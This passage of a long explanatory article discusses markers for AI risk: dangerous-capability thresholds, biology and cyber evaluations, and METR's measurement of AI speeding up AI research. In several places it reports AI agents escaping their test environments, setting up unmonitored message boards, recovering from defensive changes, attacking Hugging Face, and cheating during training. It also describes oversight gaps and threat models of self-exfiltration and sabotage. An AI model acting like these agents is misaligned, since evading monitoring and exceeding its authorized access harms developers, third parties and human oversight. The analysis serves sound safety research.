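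Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping together different failures. OpenAI's agents had found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs by accident, and AISI had connected its agents on purpose. In all of these cases, he said, nobody was monitoring the agents.

### Which risks need an animal's kind of learning?

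**Misuse** doesn't require an AI that learns like an animal, because the person using it to attack others can do the learning. If the first attempt fails, the person can work out why, try something else and ask the AI again. The AI only has to supply the knowledge or skill that the person lacks, and stored skill is enough for that. The insider in the cybersecurity case that Gekker and colleagues described needed working malicious code, not an AI that could adapt on its own. Tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons check for this kind of contribution.

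People who treat cat-level learning as the marker for serious concern can rightly reply that misuse is a different risk from an AI acting alone. It would be unfair to use the possibility of AI-assisted terrorism to refute LeCun's views on takeover. But then the marker applies only to takeover, and people should stop using it to dismiss worries about AI in general. Whether misuse could end civilization, or would kill a great many people without ending it, depends on the weapon and the defenses and has little to do with whether the AI learns like a cat.

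**Accidents** don't require animal-like learning either. The 2026 incidents were all accidents, in the sense that neither the developer nor the user intended the harm. They took skill, persistence and access to real systems. Slow learning may even make some accidents more likely, since an agent that noticed its mistakes faster might have realized that a supposed simulation was real. But better learning wouldn't prevent every accident, because Mythos 5 attacked even in situations it could describe correctly when asked.

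LeCun answered that such incidents are totally preventable, and Martin's diagnosis partly supports this. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests, and OpenAI is building more isolated test environments. But people have to take a danger seriously before they will work to prevent it. The known harm so far is small. A catastrophe would take a similar failure in a much more capable model, or in one with access to something far more dangerous than a software company's servers, but it wouldn't require the model to learn like an animal.

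**Takeover** is the strongest case for the marker, because an AI would have to keep control while people fought back. The Hugging Face incident was a small test of this. In early July, OpenAI's security team responded to an outage by blocking one route the agents had used and rebuilding the affected system, which wiped an earlier message board. On July 8, agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new board. They had recovered from a defensive change within days at most, but nobody had been trying to outwit them, and the people handling the outage didn't know the board existed. When OpenAI understood what was going on, it stopped the test runs and locked away the main model, which ended the attack.

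So the incident doesn't show that today's AI could win a long struggle. It's still plausible that AI would first have to learn more like an animal, but that claim could be wrong in two ways.

The struggle might be too short for people to benefit from their superior learning, which they can't use against an opponent they haven't noticed. The agents went from the first message on the new board to the attack on Hugging Face in about three days, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm until July 19, eight days after that.

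Lasting adaptation might also come from retraining. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating and unauthorized communication became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model. It thinks rewarding the cheating may have made the model more likely to use similar tactics later. No single agent had to remember anything, because the change carried over into every copy. An AI that gained control of its own training could adapt to its opponents in the same way, though over weeks rather than minutes. That might be too slow against people who can still cut the power, but no animal learns this way, and a test based on cats wouldn't detect it.

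## How do tests for dangerous capabilities work, and what have they found?

AI companies and government institutes also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that a specific route to serious harm requires, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a company's network. Since 2025, the leading companies have tightened their safeguards several times because of these tests, usually before they were sure a model had crossed a threshold.

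### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out much of the reasoning behind these tests in two papers for a think tank in 2024. A few companies already had policies that used such tests, an idea Karnofsky had helped develop in 2023, but they had explained little about how they chose which capabilities to watch.

The first paper, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), describes a promise that if a model has a certain capability, its developer will delay release or further development until certain protections are in place. Its main example is a model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. The developer could release such a model only in a way that reliably kept determined people from getting that advice. It would also have to store the model where terrorists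 would be very unlikely to steal it, because anyone who has a model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) may be able to undo its training to refuse. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't even keep the model.

People who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree to this commitment, and LeCun could sign it without changing his views. Those who expect the capability soon also expect the protections soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than the tests.

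In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) calls the capability in the first half a tripwire. He asks for a plausible threat model and a description clear enough to test, similar to the criteria for a good marker discussed earlier. He adds two requirements that keep the list short. The protections must be hard to put in place, since a developer could adopt easy ones right away. There must also be at least a nontrivial chance of over $100 billion in damage to society, or a substantial chance of over $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks could improve their defenses after the first incidents, before the losses grew.

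He proposed six tripwires:

- advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state program with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws
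- automating or dramatically speeding up AI research

He described the list as a sketch and expected further analysis to change it.

### Building a test

One threat model is that few people have the expertise to make a known biological weapon, but an AI could help a novice do it by standing in for an expert adviser. To test for this, testers need to know where novices fail. Karnofsky suggests a study in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI. One group of novices would work on a safe project with the expert available by chat, and another group would work without the expert. Testers could learn from the chats which steps are hardest and when advice helps most. If the expert makes no difference, the threat model may be wrong.

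Testers then build a task around the difficult step. They cannot ethically test whether people succeed at making a weapon, so they look for a harmless task that is difficult in the same way.

Testers also have to get the model to do its best, through prompting, tools or further training. This effort is called elicitation, and it is easy to do badly. Anthropic (2026) reports in its history of changes to its safety policy that some of its tests before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

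Testers need a comparison to interpret a model's score. They may give the same questions to experts, or the same task to people who have the internet but no AI model. The choice of comparison can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. If testers compared each model only with the previous one, every release might add a little help without any of them adding enough to cross the threshold. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison.

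Finally, someone has to decide how to respond to the result. Tests are usually easier than the real task, so Karnofsky recommends a buffer, with protections taking effect when a model seems close to the tripwire. It's hard to know how wide the buffer should be. Anthropic once aimed for tests that would give warning before a model grew sixfold in effective scale, but admitted in 2024 that it couldn't make such predictions with confidence.

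### Questions, trials and simulations

Question sets are the cheapest tests, and they are best at ruling out danger. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't coach someone through making a biological weapon, so a low score is reassuring if the testers elicited the model's abilities well. A high score is much harder to interpret, because answering questions is easier than coaching. As models improve, question sets reach saturation, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them or rule out danger.

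Developers can also use question sets to compare a new model with an older one. If the new model scores lower across biology than a model already judged safe, it probably doesn't need more expensive tests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this comparison can miss a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, which may matter even if the model's general scores are lower.

In an uplift trial, testers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and count how many succeed in each group. This resembles the real threat more closely because people can ask bad questions, misunderstand the answers or make mistakes in physical work. But a trial takes weeks or months, and the model may be out of date by the time the results appear.

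In a simulated environment, the model takes actions on its own. This suits cybersecurity, where testers can build a network that runs real software but belongs to no real organization, and let the model attack it. They can easily repeat the attack and see how far the model got. The main uncertainty is whether real networks are harder to attack.

Karnofsky wanted developers to design "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run within about a year. In one such test, a model would coach an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a real catastrophe, but developers would have no practical way left to find out, so he thought they should assume that it may well have the dangerous capability.

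### What the companies have agreed to watch

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* name the capabilities that call for stronger protections. In plain words, the thresholds for biology and cyber are:

| Company and version | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | **CB-1:** significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of a known kind. **CB-2:** replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. | None in its table of thresholds |
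| OpenAI, April 2025 | **High:** gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. **Critical:** enables experts to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people. | **High:** removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. |
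| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. |

Anthropic and OpenAI draw nearly the same line between helping a novice make a known weapon and helping experts make a new one. Anthropic describes the second case in more detail, as a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs from leading programs, working on a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The model would have to replace a specialist whose expertise perhaps a few hundred people in the world have.

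Anthropic's table has no cyber threshold, although its models are among the best at hacking. The company reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the worst harms, such as existential threats or destabilizing global systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but finds the omission odd. He seems right, since a company that knows its model is good at breaking into computers needs a plan for that, whether or not the harm would count as catastrophic.

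### Biology: expert answers, struggling novices

In biology, models have done far better on questions than they have at helping novices in a laboratory.

The *Virology Capabilities Test*, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Some include pictures, and the answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists answered questions matched to their specialties, with internet access, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on their own subjects. Both scores look low partly because test-takers had to identify every correct statement in a list to get any credit.

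This is good evidence that a model released in 2025 was better at answering questions about laboratory troubleshooting than most of the specialists. But each question includes a clear description of the problem, whereas a novice at a bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and carry out the advice by hand.

The research organization Active Site tested that difference in the summer of 2025 and published the results in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

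The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, but even this could plausibly have been chance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly reduced novices' chances or more than doubled them.

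The trial shows that anyone who relied on question scores would have greatly overestimated how much those models helped a beginner with the whole sequence. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable and can take a more active part in planning the work.

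The second biology threshold concerns experts, so novices are also the wrong people to study for it. Anthropic instead has participants with relevant expertise work with a model for 16 hours, and graders judge their reports. One scenario involves bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involves rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

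But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and doing computations, but bad at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered. The 15-day figure is also an estimate, and people who have just spent 16 hours with a tool may be poor judges of what they could have done without it. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of the threshold. But he complains that nobody has said which score would have crossed it, and he doubts this method will give advance warning of the model that does.

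*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous version, urges Anthropic to run more tests with people, work with others on new tests, and commission independent assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic's newest automated test for the second threshold dated from May 2026, before Mythos 5 came out.

### Cyber: a 32-step attack

AISI, the British institute whose July test went wrong, used to measure hacking ability mostly with short puzzles that each test one or two skills. A real attack links dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI built simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network, and an attacker needs 32 steps to take it over. Anthropic estimates that this would take a human expert more than ten hours.

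Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon succeeded in two of ten. With so few attempts, this difference doesn't show that either model is better at the task. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

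The same analysis argues that the first completion was a smaller leap than it seemed. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had never finished, but it had reached step 28 in its best attempt. A simple calculation shows how a score can stay at zero for a long time and then rise quickly. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, then:

chance of completing the attack = p³²

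A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would finish about 3% of the time. At 96.3%, it would finish 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview did. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps aren't equally hard and a model can retry some of them, but they show why testers should record how far a model gets as well as whether it finishes. A government that watched only for completed attacks would have had no warning until April, but it could have had one earlier by counting completed steps.

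GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper than Mythos Preview for the same amount of text, so an attacker with a fixed budget could have given it many more attempts.

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Nobody defends it, it lacks some common security tools, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could on its own attack at least small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against strong defenses. As of May, no model had completed Cooling Tower, a harder AISI simulation.

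The Hugging Face break-in two months later showed that AI agents could also attack computers outside simulations without defenders. But hundreds of agents took part, so it doesn't show what one agent could do alone.

### What happened when models reached the thresholds

Anthropic's first major response came in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called ASL-3. *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, from gentic.news, recounts that the company was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. The protections now include automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and stronger security against theft.

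The other companies were similarly cautious. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The next month, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for its threshold on weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic now treats its strongest models as having crossed the first biology threshold. When it launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model fell short of the second, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

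Anthropic changed the wording of that threshold two weeks before the June launch. The March 2025 version covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program, while the May 2026 version covers only models that can replace scarce experts. Mowshowitz considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help. Mythos 5 might well have met the 2025 threshold, judging by Anthropic's own description of the model. The company said the new wording tracks the threat better, which may be true, but agreeing on a threshold in advance is supposed to prevent this kind of change so close to a release.

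Anthropic gave the public version strong protections anyway. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public got Fable 5, which passed questions on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed. Anthropic expected the safeguards to interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much legitimate work. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. In November, organizations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work could apply for Mythos 5.2.

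The strongest response in cyber came from OpenAI. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model. Its earlier models had reached only High. OpenAI tightened security, monitored everything the model did as an agent, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It had reached its conclusion the day before the announcement, based on a few days of tests and expert judgment. This is close to what Karnofsky had in mind, because OpenAI acted on a level it had defined in advance and didn't wait for proof.

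Anthropic had been just as cautious with Mythos Preview in April, when it gave the model only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. But no threshold required this. A comment on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the company's statement that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The decision is reassuring about the company's judgment at the time, but it is little evidence of how the company would act under more commercial pressure.

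The commitments have become weaker. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, it separated what it would do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it couldn't commit to the latter alone. Its reason is that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. That is a serious argument, but part of Anthropic's promise to stop under certain conditions is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

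Mowshowitz no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects a company to reword a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though the threshold had been crossed if a model is obviously risky but technically falls short. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release so far. He would still like them to honor a threshold when they think it shouldn't count, because a promise that binds a company only when it agrees does little to constrain it.

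### Closer to harm, but only the harms people expect

These markers are much more clearly connected to catastrophe than animal-level learning is. A model that can coach a novice through making a weapon removes one of the main obstacles to an attack, while the ability to learn a maze as fast as a mouse may not make an attack any easier.

Specific markers also help people choose safeguards. If a company finds that its model can help with biological weapons, it can filter biology questions, check who is asking, and protect the model's weights from theft. The company would have no obvious safeguard to adopt if it found only that the model learns like a cat.

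Each test is specific, so it covers only a danger that someone has thought of. If routes to harm that nobody tests for made up 40% of the total risk (an invented number), even perfect tests of every other route would miss that 40%.

Karnofsky deliberately left out some dangers. He mostly considered abilities that at least some people already have, imagined AI working only through a computer, and dropped some risks because another tripwire seemed likely to give warning first. Those were sensible ways to keep the list short in 2024. But companies disagree even about dangers he included, such as persuasion. OpenAI and Anthropic have no threshold for it, while Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation in 2025.

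The Hugging Face break-in shows how a harm can fit none of the categories. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers eight ways that AI systems acting against their developers' wishes could cause a catastrophe, such as by sabotaging safety research or copying themselves out of the company. Mowshowitz points out that this analysis focuses on intentional harm. Much of the damage that OpenAI's agents did, including the effect on later training, was incidental. He thinks a list of eight dangers with an answer to each is useful, but that it can't show a company is ready for a ninth, because the company prepared its answers for those eight.

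## Is AI that speeds up AI research the marker to watch?

One of Karnofsky's six tripwires is AI that automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up. Unlike the others, this capability hurts nobody directly. It matters because it could bring forward every other danger, including those no company has listed. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for this kind of speed-up.

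### Why faster research could be dangerous

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI could take over parts of every stage of AI research, which include coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Automated researchers could work around the clock, and a company could run as many copies as its chips allowed. If they built a better AI, it could do better research and help build an even better one. Some economic models predict that this loop could compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

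Governments wouldn't move faster just because AI research did. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous ability is three years away at the old pace and a law to deal with it takes two years to pass. The law would be in place a year before the ability arrives. If AI progress doubled in speed, the ability would arrive in 18 months, six months before the law.

Safety research might speed up too, but Chan and colleagues suspect that it is harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure. A model that hides its misbehavior can look like one that has improved. They also worry about an "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers would produce more code and more decisions to check, while people who no longer did the work themselves might lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot mistakes. But AI systems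 leave extensive logs, and companies can watch them constantly, which human employees wouldn't accept. Researchers freed from writing code could spend the time on oversight or on making models more capable.

People who are waiting for AI to learn like a cat also have reason to watch this marker, because AI that speeds up AI research in general may help someone find the kind of learning that LeCun and Sutton think is missing.

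### What could slow the loop down

Some parts of research take the same time however clever the researcher is. If half of a project consists of waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half ten times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

If half of a project's work can't be sped up, the project can go at most twice as fast, even if the other half takes no time at all. Kwa, a METR researcher who tried to infer Anthropic's speed-up from how much code it produces, similarly argues that faster coding can raise output only so far if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck.

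Running more experiments at once would help, but that takes more chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who wrote the biological-anchors forecast and now works at METR, calculates how much this matters by asking how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to improve twice as fast overall.

AI improves partly because developers find better methods and partly because they train on more chips. If each used to supply half of the progress, and the number of chips keeps growing at the old rate, then better methods have to arrive three times as fast:

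0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

Finding better methods also takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the speed of discovery rises only with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor. Under a range of assumptions, Cotra gets four to nine times as much. She then raises this to roughly ten, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first and would by now be working on harder ones. By her estimate, limited computing power cancels most of the gain from faster researchers but doesn't prevent a doubling.

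Whether the loop would keep accelerating depends on a race between better researchers and harder problems:

time for next improvement = time for last improvement × (increase in difficulty / increase in research speed)

Suppose the last AI improvement took 12 months, and each improvement makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each is also 1.2 times as hard as the one before, the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and progress speeds up. If each is 1.8 times as hard, they take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and progress slows. Nobody has good measurements of either the speedup or the increase in difficulty.

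Tom Davidson, who studies this feedback loop, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the evidence from Anthropic made him much more confident that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderately more confident that runaway progress would follow. He thinks a doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still come later. Some methods may also work only in much larger models, and researchers couldn't discover those methods without more chips.

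These are good objections to the prediction that AI will reach superintelligence within months, but much weaker objections to treating AI that speeds up AI research as the marker to watch. Even if progress doubled in speed and then never accelerated again, the law in the earlier example would still be late.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how well AI does this kind of work is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the calculation, which goes like this:

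1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. A model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The logarithm makes going from one hour to two the same size of step as going from eight hours to 16.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

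Suppose a model completes eight of nine one-hour tasks, six of nine four-hour tasks and three of nine 16-hour tasks. This simple version of the curve fits those invented results exactly:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + task length / time horizon)

With a time horizon of eight hours, the simplified curve gives success rates of 89% for the one-hour tasks, 67% for the four-hour tasks and 33% for the 16-hour tasks. The real curve has another adjustable number, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

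A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish in minutes rather than work for eight hours, and it may not be reliable enough for a day's work. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip points out that many real tasks need a success rate above 50%, and shows a version of the chart at 80%. In the invented example, the 80% horizon is only two hours. For AI research, though, a model that fails half the time can still be very useful if a computer can quickly discard the failures.

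METR's first chart, in March 2025, showed that the best model had a horizon of about an hour and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

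### What critics say about the chart

METR's chart measures software tasks, but according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share it to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the human workforce. Even within software, real work is messier than these tasks. When METR ran an AI agent on a small set of real programming tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). That agent is long out of date, but automatic tests can still miss problems that a colleague would notice.

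The numbers are also imprecise, especially for long tasks. The task set that METR (2026) revised in January has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, but METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Changing the mix of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%. It also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, so the measured trend depends partly on which tasks METR picks.

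By spring, the best models could do nearly everything in the set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. This saturation hides progress just when a marker is most useful.

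METR conceded much of this. It had already called its ranges "still very wide", and in January it published a note in which Kwa explained the measure's limits and corrected misreadings. It then wrote longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. But on coding and optimization, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on the hard-to-score tasks.

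Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar pattern in other data. Progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That concentration is a strong objection to using the chart to predict office work in general, but a weaker objection to using it for AI research, because so much of AI research is programming. The chart provides the least evidence about how well models choose which ideas to pursue, and if they stay bad at that, people will remain a bottleneck.

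In January 2026, Cotra, who has spent years forecasting AI, gave a median guess of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. By March, she thought this was much too low.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A time horizon shows what a model can do alone on a test, but not whether AI is helping a company build better models faster. METR tried to find that out directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

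METR's team worked at Anthropic from mid-August until late October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but no money. METR's team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them and was not given the chance (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

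Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic uses to combine many test scores into one. The answer varies a good deal with how METR did the calculation:

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
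| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

Bot Mutiny gives possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025.

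Scores from unreleased models strengthened the evidence that progress had sped up. Based on public models alone, you could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal scores rule out that reading, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself). Outsiders tracking only released models would have had weaker and later evidence of the change.

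How much of the speed-up AI caused is harder to determine. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the reason. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without people, though staff described "signs of life".

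METR's finding is more believable because the team doesn't seem to have been looking for it. Mowshowitz reports that they hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

But outsiders can't fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this to avoid giving away information that could speed up its competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That may be the most worrying conclusion in the assessment, and readers can't see the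 analysis behind it. The public evidence shows that Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster on well-specified tasks, but readers have to trust METR for the 80%.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, as explained in Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. For that to count:

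- Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two.
- The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without it.
- AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

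This is much more precise than a phrase like "meaningful uplift", but even a precise threshold leaves room for argument when the result is close. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up was less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not.

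Anthropic's view changed within weeks. While preparing to sell shares to the public, it warned in a filing for investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10 it filed an amendment saying that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". It added that the decision didn't rest on what it had observed from current models.

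The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. According to the card, Anthropic didn't think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and the model didn't seem close to replacing the whole research staff. The card and the filing can both be right, because the card covers one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. Cotra went further, concluding from METR's findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

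Counting expected progress is sensible, because test scores measure research that has already happened. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterward. A company that waited for proof would probably act too late. But a forecast is harder to check than a score, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much faster it expects progress to be, or when.

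Anthropic says it is "evaluating the implications" and will publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in its newsroom or on its policy page. The policy does set out plans for this stage:

- Record the most important AI development work, and use AI to look for threats from employees and from the AI systems themselves.
- Carry out ambitious research on security.
- Test systematically whether models behave as intended, by studying their inner workings and by trying to provoke bad behavior.
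- Get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its reward program for outside testers combined.
- Report on progress, with outside review.

None of these is a pause, and the policy's stricter measures are only recommendations for the whole industry. The plans are a reasonable response to the loss of oversight that Chan and colleagues describe, because they would help people see what automated researchers are doing. But they do little about the lack of time for everyone else, since better record-keeping at Anthropic doesn't give a government the two years it might need to pass a law.

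### Other ways to measure automation

**AI's share of the work** can be a misleading measure of how much AI speeds up research. Chan and colleagues cite a report that AI generates half of the new code at Google, but a company can produce much more code without doing much more research, and the share of code doesn't show who chose the experiments. They suggest tracking how human researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how often it lets AI make high-stakes decisions. They also want companies to review past AI-generated work and count the errors that reviewers missed. If AI made more of the important decisions while those errors increased, that would be a clear reason to worry.

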